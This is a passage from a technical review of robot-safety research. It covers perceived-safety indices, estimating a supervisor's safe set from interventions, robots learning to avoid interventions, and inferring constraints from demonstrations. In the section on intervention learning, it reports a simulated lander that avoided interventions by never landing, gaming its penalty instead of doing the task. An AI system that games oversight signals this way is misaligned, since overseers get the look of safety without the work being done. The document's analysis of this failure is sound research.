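| Index, first and second trials | 0.94, 0.94 | 0.88, 0.83 |

Pandey and colleagues read a low ρ as a sign that people feel safe. They say casualties had lower values because they felt safer and more comfortable, probably since they expected the robot to come close. But casualties gave lower ratings on both questions about safety, and the paper also concludes that bystanders reported feeling safer. If ρ measures how safe people feel, these two claims can't both be right.

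This is because ρ measures how safe people feel relative to what their distance from the robot predicts. A person who gives a middling rating to a robot right in front of them gets a low ρ, because the distance predicts a worse rating. A person who gives a high rating to a robot across the room gets a ρ near 1, because the distance predicts a high rating. Working backwards from the averages gives a rough idea of how different the two situations were. An index of 0.85 with a ρ of 0.29 corresponds to a stationary robot about 2.3 metres away, and an index of 0.94 with a ρ of 0.97 to one about 3.5 metres away. These distances are rough because averaging and taking powers don't commute. The casualties felt less safe than the bystanders, but not by as much as their closeness to the robot would suggest.

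The same confusion affects Pandey and colleagues' conclusion about repeated exposure. They report that perceived safety declined among casualties, citing a fall in their index from 0.88 in the first trials to 0.83 in the second. Yet the same casualties' own ratings rose from 3.58 to 4.11. If each person's ρ was the same in both trials, as the method implies, the index could fall only because the robot was closer or approaching faster, and a change in feeling would not have affected it. The ratings are direct evidence of how casualties felt, and they suggest that casualties felt safer with practice, as Pandey and colleagues had predicted.

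Bystanders' values of ρ varied much more, up to 2.87, which Pandey and colleagues take as a sign of greater individual differences. Some of this variation may come from the formula. When a robot is far away, changing ρ hardly changes the index, so small differences between ratings can produce very large differences in ρ. For example, if the fraction in the brackets is 0.94, raising ρ from 0.29 to 2.87 lowers the index only from 0.98 to 0.84. Pandey and colleagues also sorted people into types by their index and suggest that robots could adapt to each type, but several of the types contained only two to four people.

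The index still partly reflected how people felt. It correlated with the overall safety ratings at 0.45 for bystanders and 0.51 for casualties, and casualties who felt relaxed tended to have a higher index. But a correlation of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, even with an exponent for each person. The overall ratings are also hard to interpret because the scale runs from "Unsafe" to "Overly Safe", so someone who gives a robot a 7 may mean that it is too cautious.

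The interpretation of ρ affects where a robot would drive. Pandey and colleagues suggest low values of ρ for robots that need to work close to people. Suppose a designer programs the robot to keep the index at 0.6 or more while it approaches at 0.75 m/s, with the same assumed brakes. With the bystanders' average ρ, the robot has to stay 2.65 metres away, but with the casualties' average it may come as close as 1.30 metres, even though the casualties reported feeling less safe.

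The exponent ρ can't change the distance at which the index reaches zero. In this case that distance is 0.74 metres for everyone, which is the stopping distance plus the 0.46 metres, so even a ρ close to zero could not bring the robot nearer than the formula's physical limit. Pandey and colleagues kept ρ at 1 while the robot was running and fitted the personal values afterwards, so the robot never came closer to any of their casualties because of that person's low exponent.

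## Learning a supervisor's idea of safety from interventions

A person who takes over from a robot has decided that it is heading for trouble, so the robot's position and speed at that moment show roughly what that person considers unsafe. In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) used past interventions to estimate a supervisor's safe set, meaning the situations the supervisor considers safe. The robots then stay inside that set, so the supervisor has less reason to step in. The method is meant for one person watching many robots, such as a driver in charge of a fleet of delivery vehicles, who has little attention to spare for needless interventions.

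### A safety filter with the wrong model of the robot

McPherson and colleagues model the supervisor as a kind of safety filter. Unlike an engineer's filter, which uses the robot's real dynamics, the supervisor relies on a mental model of how the robot moves, which may be wrong. This model gives the supervisor their own value function, and they step in when its value falls to their safety margin, μ (mu).

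This can work without people solving equations in their heads. McPherson and colleagues cite cognitive science research suggesting that people predict how physical scenes will unfold by running rough mental simulations. But they aimed to build better teams and did not try to confirm how people think.

Real supervisors aren't perfectly consistent, so the model adds normally distributed noise to the level at which they act, to account for misjudged distances and varying reaction times. Researchers usually describe inconsistent people with the exponential model from inverse reinforcement learning, but Scobee explains in his dissertation that it doesn't suit this case because it would make an intervention exponentially more likely in states with higher values. The value is highest far from any obstacle, so the exponential model would predict that supervisors mostly step in as early as they can.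 A state with a value of 3 would be about 20 times as likely to trigger an intervention as a state with a value of zero, where the robot is about to become unsafe. A normal distribution peaks at μ and falls away on both sides, as the interventions of a slightly erratic filter would.

### Finding the mental model that fits

The estimator works through a library of candidate mental models, each with its own value function V, computed in advance. Suppose a supervisor has intervened p times, at states x₁ to xₚ. If a candidate is right, its values at those states are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The likelihood of the data is then

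(2πσ²)^(−p/2) × exp(−Σ(V(xⱼ) − μ)² / 2σ²)

The μ that maximises this is the mean of the values, and the best σ² is their variance. Once we put those in, the sum of squares equals pσ², so the exponential comes to e^(−p/2) for every candidate. The likelihood becomes

(2πσ²)^(−p/2) × e^(−p/2)

which grows as σ² shrinks. The best candidate is therefore the one whose values have the smallest spread at the points where the person intervened. In other words, it is the mental model under which all the interventions happened at about the same level of danger.

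Suppose a supervisor takes over the braking robot from earlier, which actually brakes at 2 m/s², when it is 0.9 metres from a person and moving at 1 m/s, 2.2 metres away at 2 m/s, and 4.8 metres away at 3 m/s. The value is the distance to the person minus the stopping distance, in metres.

| Candidate braking | V at 1 m/s | V at 2 m/s | V at 3 m/s | Mean (μ) | Standard deviation (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
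| 1 m/s² | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 2 m/s² (real) | 0.65 | 1.20 | 2.55 | 1.47 | 0.80 |
| 4 m/s² | 0.78 | 1.70 | 3.68 | 2.05 | 1.21 |

The supervisor's margin seems to vary from 0.65 to 2.55 metres if we assume the real brakes, but it is always close to 0.3 metres if we assume weak ones. The estimate is therefore that the supervisor thinks the brakes are weak and wants a small extra margin.

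The estimator could not have reached that conclusion from interventions at a single speed. If all three had happened at 2 m/s, each candidate would have subtracted one fixed stopping distance from every value, so the spreads would have been identical. The estimator needs interventions from varied situations to distinguish weak brakes from a wide margin. Inverse reinforcement learning can have similar trouble distinguishing a false belief from a preference.

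McPherson and colleagues used a simulated car that always moves at speed 3 and can turn by at most 1 radian per second, so the candidates differed in their maximum turn rates. The tightest circle the car can drive has a radius of 3, its speed divided by its maximum turn rate. One participant's interventions best fitted a maximum turn rate of 0.75, so that person expected the car to need a radius of 4 and therefore to start turning sooner.

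How much sooner this participant expects the car to turn depends on the obstacle. A car heading straight for the centre of a round obstacle of radius R, with a turning radius r, has to start turning at least √(R² + 2Rr) from the centre. If R is 1, the real car must start turning at least 2.65 from the centre, but this participant would expect it to start at least 3 away.

The smallest-spread rule can select an absurd candidate. A car that cannot turn at all will hit an obstacle straight ahead from any distance, so every such state has the same negative value. If a supervisor intervened only against cars driving head-on, the candidate that assumes cars cannot turn would have no spread, and the rule would select it. An extended version of the method prevents this by requiring μ to be zero or more, on the grounds that people intend to act before they expect a crash to be unavoidable.

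Once the robots have a supervisor's value function, they use it in their own safety filters and turn as hard as they can when its value falls to μ. McPherson and colleagues prove that this eliminates needless interventions if the supervisor is perfectly consistent and the robots know the supervisor's safe set. A robot that has noticed an obstacle will never cross the supervisor's boundary, so any robot that does cross it needs help. A noisy supervisor will still step in early about half the time. The robots can allow for this by turning at μ + 2σ. Under a normal distribution, this would avoid about 97 per cent of the interventions, but the detours would be longer.

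### Three teams of simulated robots

McPherson and colleagues recruited 12 people aged 18 to 29 for a test in three phases. Participants first drove the car with a keyboard for a minute to get used to how it handled. They then repeatedly watched a car drive towards an obstacle and chose when to intervene. The estimator fitted a turn rate between 0 and 3 to each person's interventions.

In the final phase, they supervised teams of robots crossing a screen with ten obstacles. Each time a robot approached an obstacle, it had a 20 per cent chance of failing to detect it, and the supervisor could prevent a crash by removing the obstacle in time. Each removal lost the supervisor half as many points as a crash, and a new obstacle appeared elsewhere. A supervisor considering just those two penalties should have removed an obstacle only when a crash seemed more likely than not.

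Each team used a different safe set. The standard set came from the car's real dynamics. The conservative set did too, but it treated every obstacle as twice its actual size. The learned set came from the participant's own interventions. Participants compared two teams at a time. An intervention counted as needless if every robot near the obstacle had noticed it and would have avoided it.

The reported comparisons cover 11 people, who had made 440 interventions in the second phase. Those interventions were also used to predict needless interventions in the third phase. If a person had intervened at a state inside a team's safe set, that team's robots would not yet have started to turn there, so the same person would probably intervene needlessly again.

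| Safe set | Earlier interventions inside it | Predicted needless interventions, relative to standard | Average needless interventions per trial | Observed, relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 397 of 440 | 100% | 12.54 | 100% |
| Learned | 220 of 440 | 55% | 7.31 | 58% |
| Conservative | 115 of 440 | 29% | 4.68 | 37% |

The 220 is half of the total because the learned boundary lies at the mean. The predictions were good for such a simple model. The learned and conservative sets both led to significantly fewer needless interventions than the standard set (p = 0.033 and p < 0.01, respectively), but did not differ significantly from each other.

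The benefits to the supervisors were less clear. Participants did not trust the learned team significantly more than the standard team (p = 0.21), and they did not prefer it to the conservative team (p = 0.8). McPherson and colleagues had expected them to prefer the learned team to the conservative one because the learned set gave shorter detours for 9 of the 11 participants. They suspect that people cared more about being able to tell what the robots were doing. Some participants' learned sets were also very similar to the conservative set.

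The experiment is therefore good evidence that robots should turn earlier than they physically need to, but it gives little reason to fit the turning point to each person. Treating obstacles as twice their size requires no data, and it had the lowest average. Sets learned from each person might still be worthwhile where detours are a serious drawback. Testing that would require comparing them with a fixed set about as cautious as the average learned set.

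Some of the needless interventions had a reasonable basis. Robots failed to notice the obstacle in one approach out of five, and a supervisor could not see whether a robot had noticed it. Even a supervisor who knew the exact turn rate could reasonably worry about a robot that was still driving straight ahead. Turning early helps partly because it shows the supervisor that the robot has noticed the obstacle.

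### Supervisors who overrate the robot

McPherson and colleagues assume that supervisors are never overconfident, meaning that a supervisor already wants to step in by the time a robot has left its real safe set. If this holds, the learned safe set lies inside the real one, so a robot that stays in the learned set is safe as well as looking safe.

Without that assumption the method is dangerous. Suppose a supervisor believes the car can turn at 2 radians per second, which would give it a turning radius of 1.5. With an obstacle of radius 1 and no extra margin, the supervisor would think the car could safely wait to turn until it was 2 from the obstacle's centre. The real car has to start turning when it is at least 2.65 from the centre. A robot that adopted the supervisor's boundary would detect the obstacle but still hit it.

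Because the library included turn rates up to 3, the estimator could have identified supervisors like this. But McPherson and colleagues decided to keep only people whose learned set was at least as cautious as the standard one. They don't say whether this is why only 11 of the 12 recruits appear in the comparisons. The experiment did not test what happens when the robots learn from an overconfident supervisor.

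Even the data they kept show some sign of the problem. Of the 440 interventions, 397 were inside the standard safe set. The other 43, about 10 per cent, came when the car could no longer avoid the obstacle by turning. Those supervisors were cautious on average but sometimes acted too late.

Slow reactions may explain some of these cases. At speed 3, a delay of 0.3 seconds lets the car travel another 0.9, which is more than the difference between turning at 3 and turning at 2.65. A delay can only make people act late, but the model treats reaction time as noise that is just as likely to make them act early. The estimated boundary will therefore be closer to the obstacle than the person intended.

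Scobee acknowledged that interventions supply data only when things look bad. This limit mattered little in the experiment, where the researchers could stage as many near-crashes as they wanted. But a working robot that respects a learned boundary will prompt fewer interventions, which leaves less data for correcting the boundary if it is wrong. The estimator also doesn't use the states in which the supervisor left the robot alone. Those states would be informative if the supervisor was paying attention, but a robot usually can't detect whether they were.

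### What makes people step in

In McPherson and colleagues' model, a supervisor's decision depends only on the robot's current state and noise. Later experiments suggest that people also consider what the robot did before.

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each supervise a robot arm through 64 attempts to place a coloured shape in its matching hole. Participants could grab the arm and correct it at any time. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts for half the participants and 25 per cent for the other half.

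| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected although it would have succeeded | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Not corrected although it would have failed | 2.8% | 11.3% |

People let fewer of the competent robot's mistakes through, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and let more through. The researchers suggest that people held the competent robot to a higher standard and gave the incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. If so, a boundary learned while a robot is clumsy may be too lax once the robot has improved and the same person has become stricter.

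These error rates also help show when a robot can treat silence as approval. Combined with the robots' success rates, they imply that about 1 per cent of the competent robot's uncorrected attempts would have failed, compared with about 26 per cent of the incompetent robot's. The paper gives 7.1 and 4.1 per cent respectively, which do not follow from its other figures, and advises designers to be warier of silence when the robot is competent. The error rates support the opposite advice, because the incompetent robot fails more often and people let a larger share of its failures through.

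Operators' experience with robots also affects when they intervene and how much they help. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. In each tunnel, participants could intervene once by giving the robot a point to head for, and the researchers then simulated the result. The 11 novices intervened earlier than the others. The robot did not explore significantly more with their help than when left alone (p = 0.13), but it did explore more with help from intermediate and experienced operators. In one tunnel, the robot did better without any help.

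The novices were nevertheless about as confident in their interventions as the experienced operators, with average ratings of 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10, so a robot could not have identified the useless interventions by asking people how sure they were. The exact p-values warrant some caution because the study had only five experienced operators and the analysis treats each person's four runs as independent. But the pattern is what the supervisor model would predict if novices underrated the robot's ability to recover on its own. Several experienced operators said they had waited to see whether it would recover.

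Other researchers have looked for the trigger in the robot's recent motion. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) trained a model on corrections by 120 people supervising an arm in the same shape-placing task. The model used seven features of the motion, such as whether the arm was heading straight for the hole. It predicted the corrections better than a model that used only the efficiency of the path, the feature the exponential account relies on. They conclude that people respond to the history of the motion as well as its current state. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of history, because both models received the whole sequence, but it does show that inefficiency alone explains the corrections poorly. Many participants waited until the arm had almost finished before correcting it.

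*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about history. The researchers recorded eight people supervising simulated robot arms that were learning three tasks. For each moment, they estimated how good the robot's chosen action was relative to the best one available. This ratio was nearly the same whether or not people intervened. Progress, meaning the change in how promising the robot's situation was over the last few steps, predicted interventions better. People tended to step in after progress had stalled or reversed.

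Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a simple model in which the chance of an intervention jumps when recent progress falls below a threshold. They then ranked six learning algorithms by how well each did with these simulated supervisors, and got the same order as with real people. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) also uses a simulated expert that responds to recent history. The expert steps in when errors over a window of recent states add up to a threshold, or at once if a single error is critical.

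This seriously challenges any model that looks only at the present, but it doesn't refute the safe-set account of danger. The value in these experiments measured prospects of finishing a task, not distance from a collision, and a stalled arm is usually in no danger of hitting anybody. People may well wait to see whether a slow robot recovers but step in immediately when a fast one approaches a wall. A robot receives impatient takeovers and safety interventions through the same button or joystick. If it treats an impatient takeover as a safety judgement, it will mark a harmless state as dangerous.

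### Robots that learn to avoid interventions

Most robots that learn from interventions don't estimate a safe set. HG-DAgger (2019) trains the robot to copy what the person does after taking over. According to the survey *No Free Checker* (2026), HG-DAgger also uses the states in which drivers took over to set a threshold on the robot's uncertainty, so that the robot can flag similar states later. That threshold resembles μ, but it applies to how unfamiliar a state is rather than how close the robot is to harm.

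In other methods, the robot decides when to hand over control. ThriftyDAgger requests help in unfamiliar or risky states, within a set limit on the supervisor's time, and *TimelyDAgger* (2026) uses feedback from earlier takeovers to adjust when it requests help. With these methods, people don't have to watch the robot constantly, but the timing of a takeover reflects the robot's threshold rather than when the person would have become alarmed.

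RLIF (Luo et al., 2024) uses only the fact that somebody intervened. The robot receives a penalty for each intervention and learns by reinforcement to avoid them. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) worked out when this method teaches a robot its task.

A policy (a rule for choosing actions) can be described by how often it leads the robot to take each action in each state, with later moments counting for less. All the possible descriptions form a convex shape with flat faces, called a polytope. The expected rate of interventions is a linear function on this shape, so the policies that minimise it lie on a corner, an edge or a face. If a supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, the minimum is a single corner and the robot learns the task perfectly. If the supervisor objects only to one bad action in one state,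 the minimum is a large face, and most of the policies on it may be useless.

Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in task performance between any two policies on that face. They also prove that, unless the face contains only one pattern of behaviour, any rule for picking a policy from the face will pick one that another policy on the face would outperform at some task.

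Their clearest example is a simulated lunar lander. An artificial supervisor applied a sensible safety rule, stopping the run whenever the lander descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground, so it never landed. The braking robot could likewise satisfy a nervous supervisor by never going near anyone.

Pronovost and colleagues' remedy, RIFT, starts from a policy that has already learned something about the task, usually by imitating demonstrations. RIFT penalizes the robot for each intervention and, less heavily, for departing from the original policy. The robot therefore learns to avoid interventions in a way that stays close to the original policy, which allows the lander to land. This works only if the original policy contains information that the interventions lack. When the researchers started from a policy trained on interventions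 alone, which succeeded about half the time, RIFT hardly improved it.

RIFT also coped better with imperfect supervisors. The table gives success rates on the lander task.

| Supervisor's behaviour | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Intervenes at once | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Intervenes 32 steps late | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Fails to intervene at 80% of the steps that call for it | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| Intervenes needlessly in 80% of otherwise good runs | 0.47 | 0.92 |
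| Intervenes needlessly in 99% of otherwise good runs | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Needless interventions harmed RIFT more than missed ones. Each needless intervention ended the run, so the robot never saw what would have come next, while a missed one only weakened the penalty. These errors were random, so they averaged out. But a supervisor who overrates a robot's brakes misses the same dangerous states every time, and more data won't correct that.

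All the supervisors in these experiments were programs. When Teegavarapu and colleagues tested RLIF with four people supervising simulated robot arms, it failed to learn the tasks in the time available. Their own method gives the robot a temporary bonus for the actions people take while correcting it. This encourages the robot to explore in the direction of the correction without having to copy it exactly, which is useful because they found that people's corrections were far from optimal.

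In another experiment, Pronovost and colleagues made the supervisor overcautious by having it object to some of the descent speeds that an expert lander normally uses. With RIFT, the lander adapted by descending more slowly than either the expert or its original policy, and it sometimes circled back for a second attempt if it missed the landing area. Deferring to the supervisor made the task take longer in this case, but the lander could still complete it.

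The opposite error had worse results. When the supervisor watched only the lander's horizontal motion, RIFT learned to avoid interventions, but some of its landers still crashed into the ground.

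## Inferring safety constraints from demonstrations

Unlike an intervention, a demonstration shows a task in which nothing has gone wrong, so a robot has to infer what is off limits from what the person didn't do. This is difficult because people also leave out many things that are safe. A recording of somebody crossing a warehouse shows only one path, and most of the thousands of others would have been harmless.

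### A better route that nobody took

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) presents a way to identify which of the paths a person didn't take are evidence of a constraint. The method assumes that the learner knows how the robot can move, where it must start and finish, and what the person was trying to minimize, such as path length. If a path that was better by that measure was physically possible, a competent person would have taken it unless something on it was off limits. A worse path provides no such evidence, because the person had no reason to take it anyway.

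Their algorithm first collects paths that are more efficient than the demonstrations, using hit-and-run sampling. It starts from one such path, changes it by a random amount in a random direction, checks that the result is still more efficient and physically possible, and repeats. It then divides the space into cells and looks for a way to label them safe or unsafe so that every cell on a demonstration is safe and every more efficient path contains at least one unsafe cell.

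Chou and colleagues illustrated this on a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstrations, there are 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, possible labellings. The table shows how many remain.

| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using only the demonstrated paths | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Also using the cheaper paths | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

More demonstrations would not help choose among the last three. Those three differ on two cells, and no task has a more efficient path that goes through only one of those cells.

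A long, more efficient path is weak evidence, since it shows only that at least one of its cells is unsafe. The algorithm therefore also keeps most of a demonstration fixed and varies a short stretch. If the more efficient path differs from the demonstration at a single point, that point must be unsafe. To find which cells are certainly unsafe, the algorithm labels each cell safe in turn and checks whether any consistent labelling remains. If none does, the cell must be unsafe.

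Chou and colleagues prove that these guarantees can cover only an outer shell of the forbidden region, no thicker than the distance the robot moves in one time step. Any path that goes deeper has already crossed the shell, so the shell alone could explain why the path is unsafe. A complete shell would be enough to keep a robot out, but the learned shell can have gaps. Along a long straight edge, for example, there may be no shorter path that enters the region at just one point.

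In a 2019 follow-up, *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson described the forbidden region with simple shapes such as boxes instead of a grid. Their method labels each state as guaranteed safe, guaranteed unsafe or unsure, and a cautious robot can avoid the unsure ones. If the method isn't allowed enough boxes, a state it labels guaranteed safe may be unsafe.

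People don't find the lowest-cost path, so Chou and colleagues also tried their original method on people steering a car in a simulator. They treated any path with a cost below 90 per cent of the human's as certainly unsafe. Between 90 and 100 per cent, they lowered the probability that the path was unsafe steadily to zero. The method still located the obstacles roughly, but with more error than in any of their other experiments.

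Sampling whole paths also gets harder as robots gain joints. Newer methods use a local test, known as the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. If a path x is the cheapest one that satisfies a constraint g(x) ≤ 0, then

∇cost(x) + λ∇g(x) = 0, with λ ≥ 0 and λg(x) = 0

In words, any small change that would improve the path would also violate the constraint. The multiplier λ can be above zero only where the path touches the constraint's edge, so a demonstration contains no information about limits the person never reached. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) uses these conditions to learn from recordings alone, since letting a robot explore to find its limits can be costly or unsafe. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, apply them to video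 with depth information. Their system tracks a few points on each object and infers limits on distance and orientation that would make the recorded motion nearly optimal. When it plans a new motion, it adds a margin based on its accumulated prediction errors.

### The likeliest constraint

The original method can leave many possible constraints and gives no principled way to choose between them. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank them with the noisily rational model, in which a trajectory's probability rises exponentially with its reward. A constraint C removes the trajectories that violate it, and the probabilities of the others rise so that they still add up to one. If C allows all N demonstrations, their probability is

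P(demonstrations | C) = exp(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / Z(C)^N

where R₁ to R_N are the rewards of the demonstrations and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over every trajectory that C allows. The top of the fraction doesn't depend on C. The likeliest constraint is therefore the one that makes Z(C) smallest without ruling out a demonstration. In other words, it rules out the trajectories that the person would most probably have taken if they had been free to.

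Taken literally, this rule forbids everything that nobody demonstrated, because each extra ban makes Z(C) smaller. Scobee and Sastry therefore add bans one at a time. Each candidate forbids a single state, action or feature, such as driving on a marked area. The algorithm discards any candidate that a demonstration violates and, from the rest, adopts the one that the largest share of expected trajectories would violate. It then recalculates the expected trajectories and looks for the next ban. The bans chosen by this greedy search always remove at least 63 per cent as much probability as the best possible set of the same size.

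The search stops when a new ban does too little to bring the predicted behaviour closer to the demonstrated behaviour. Scobee and Sastry measured this gap with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they become more different. They generally required each new ban to reduce the divergence by more than 0.1.

On a simulated grid of 81 cells with 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found only real bans, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom right corner, so hardly anyone would have made that move even if it had been allowed. With fewer demonstrations or a lower threshold, the algorithm inferred more false bans.

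Scobee and Sastry also tested the algorithm on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. They divided the floor into squares one foot wide. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle and marked enough of its squares to make walking through any part of it unlikely, though it missed some. It also marked three empty squares. A lower threshold might have filled in the rest of the obstacle, at the risk of marking more empty squares.

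This was a favourable test because Scobee and Sastry also had recordings of people walking across the same floor without the obstacle. They learned the reward from those walks, so it reflected much of how people prefer to walk. Most workplaces have no recordings from before the hazard was there.

### An example with three routes

Suppose a person can take one of three routes, with rewards of 0, −1 and −2, and takes the second in all ten demonstrations. If each route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward, the routes have weights of 1, 0.368 and 0.135, which add up to 1.503. With no route banned, the second has a probability of 0.368/1.503, or 0.245. Banning the first route reduces the total to 0.503 and raises that probability to 0.731. Banning the third as well raises it to 1.

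| Banned | Probability of the middle route | KL divergence | Likelihood of all ten demonstrations, relative to no ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.245 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Best route | 0.731 | 0.31 | about 57,000 |
| Best and third routes | 1 | 0 | about 1.3 million |

The first ban is well supported if the rewards are right. The second ban increases the likelihood of the data by a further factor of about 23 and reduces the KL divergence by 0.31, which is above the threshold of 0.1. The algorithm therefore forbids a route even though its only known fault is that it is worse than the one people took.

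If only the best route were off limits, all ten people would still choose the middle one about 4 per cent of the time, so the data offer some support for the second ban. But a single demonstration would lead to the same result, because the KL divergence would still fall by 0.31. One person would choose the middle route 73 per cent of the time even without the second ban, so that choice is almost no evidence about the third route. Scobee and Sastry chose the KL divergence because it doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, but that is a weakness here because ten such choices are much stronger evidence than one.

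The result also depends on the assumed level of noise in the person's choices. If the person were ten times more consistent, with rewards of 0, −10 and −20, they would almost never take the third route by accident. Banning it would not help explain the demonstrations, so the algorithm would leave it open. With the original noise level, the algorithm leaves the third route open only if its reward is below about −3.25.

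Mistakenly banning a safe route does no harm until something blocks the middle route, and then the robot has no route left. The method can also fail to ban an unsafe route. If even one person in a thousand takes it, the algorithm can't ban it, because it only considers constraints that every demonstration respects. Scobee and Sastry suggest relaxing this requirement in future work.

### Learning from several tasks

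One remedy for inferring too many bans is to watch people do different tasks in the same place. If a second task takes somebody down the third route, the robot learns that the route is allowed. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea for robots with continuous motions. The method trains a separate policy for each task under the current estimate of the constraint. It then looks for the constraint that best separates the policies' behavior from the experts' across all the tasks, and repeats both steps.

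The method was tested on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls, but doing so counted as a violation, and the learner had to infer where the walls were from demonstrations of ten tasks. A neural network trained on one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training a separate network on each task and taking the average or maximum of their outputs also failed, because each network had no data about the corridors used in the other tasks. A network trained on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the real maze.

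This approach assumes that the same constraint applies to every task. A worker might avoid a corridor only when carrying acid. If a robot pooled those trips with ordinary deliveries through the corridor, it would infer that the corridor is safe for carrying acid too.

Even with several tasks, recovering the exact constraint takes a lot of data. Kim and colleagues prove that it is possible with as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs. Each policy must be optimal, must reach the limit set by the constraint, and must not be a mixture of the others. Scobee and Sastry's small grid has 81 cells and 8 possible moves, so meeting this condition would take 648 such policies.

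Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery of the constraint too strong a goal, because a robot only needs to be right about the situations it meets in its tasks. They prove a weaker guarantee for new tasks from the same distribution. With enough training tasks, the robot will on average perform nearly as well as the experts and violate the true constraint hardly more than they do. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many training tasks. Because the guarantee covers only the average, the robot could still do badly on an unusual task.

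Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem across the field. Different constraints can explain the same demonstrations equally well, so the data alone can't identify the true one. Different combinations of rewards and constraints can also produce the same behaviour, which is why most methods assume that the reward is known. Researchers often favour the smallest of the remaining constraints. In the three-route example, a method that did this would apply a fixed penalty for each ban and keep the second ban only if the penalty was low.

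### Keeping track of uncertainty

Another remedy is to give each possible constraint a probability instead of choosing one. Liu and colleagues describe a Bayesian method of this kind, by Papadimitriou and colleagues, which starts with a prior belief about the constraints and updates it with each demonstration. Suppose that, before seeing any data, we give the best and third routes a 10 per cent chance each of being off limits, independently of one another. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

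| | After one demonstration | After ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Best route is off limits | 25% | over 99.9% |
| Third route is off limits | 11% | 72% |

Unlike the stopping rule, this calculation accounts for the amount of evidence. After ten demonstrations, the robot can be nearly sure about the best route but still doubtful about the third. It might use the third route in an emergency, or ask somebody first. The result still depends on the prior and the assumed noise.

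Liu and colleagues also describe a method by Subramanian and colleagues in which the designer chooses a confidence level. The method returns a constraint that, with that level of confidence, is at least as strict as the true one, and it can indicate when more demonstrations are needed. It produces some unnecessary bans in order to miss fewer real ones, which is a reasonable tradeoff where a missed ban could injure someone.

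These methods don't distinguish between minor and serious violations. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, point out that a self-driving car should treat hitting a pedestrian very differently from brushing a branch. In their method, a person sorts demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and says roughly how far apart the groups are. In the usual model of preferences, a demonstration whose average reward is 1 point higher than another's has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Papadimitriou and Brown subtract a margin from the better demonstration's reward. With a margin of 2, the difference must be 3 points to give the same 73 per cent chance, so the algorithm learns a heavier penalty for the behaviour in the worse group.

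In simulations, this method recovered constraints of differing severity more accurately than earlier ones. However, it needs recordings of violations, and people can't safely produce them for the most serious violations. It also treats constraints as penalties, which a large enough reward can outweigh. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents an algorithm, SafeQIL, that makes a similar compromise. It estimates the value of each action by combining its expected reward with an assessment of its safety, and it allows potentially unsafe steps if they make a high-reward trajectory much more likely. This trade-off is easier to accept when the risk is minor damage such as scuffed paint than when it is a collision with a person.

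### The demonstrator's brakes and the robot's

Even if all these methods worked perfectly, they could learn something other than the keep-out set. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a perfect learner recovers the set of states from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid failure. Control engineers call this set the backward reachable tube, and it contains everything outside the largest safe set. A competent driver never enters the tube, because a collision would follow, so recordings of a driver who avoids only collisions are identical to recordings of one who avoids the whole tube.

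To test this, Qadri and colleagues trained simulated drivers to steer around a circular obstacle in two cars, one of which could turn and change speed about twice as sharply as the other. They collected about 200 demonstrations and applied Kim and colleagues' method to them. The learned constraints resembled the tubes the researchers calculated from the cars' dynamics, and the constraint was larger for the less agile car.

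The learned constraint therefore depends on the demonstrator's vehicle as well as on the obstacle. The braking robot from earlier travels at 2 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and needs 1 metre to stop. If the demonstrator's vehicle could brake at only 1 m/s², the learned constraint begins 2 metres from the person at that speed, and the robot stays 1 metre farther away than it needs to. This limit looks the same as that of the cautious observer who underrated the robot's brakes, but the demonstrator was right about their own vehicle.

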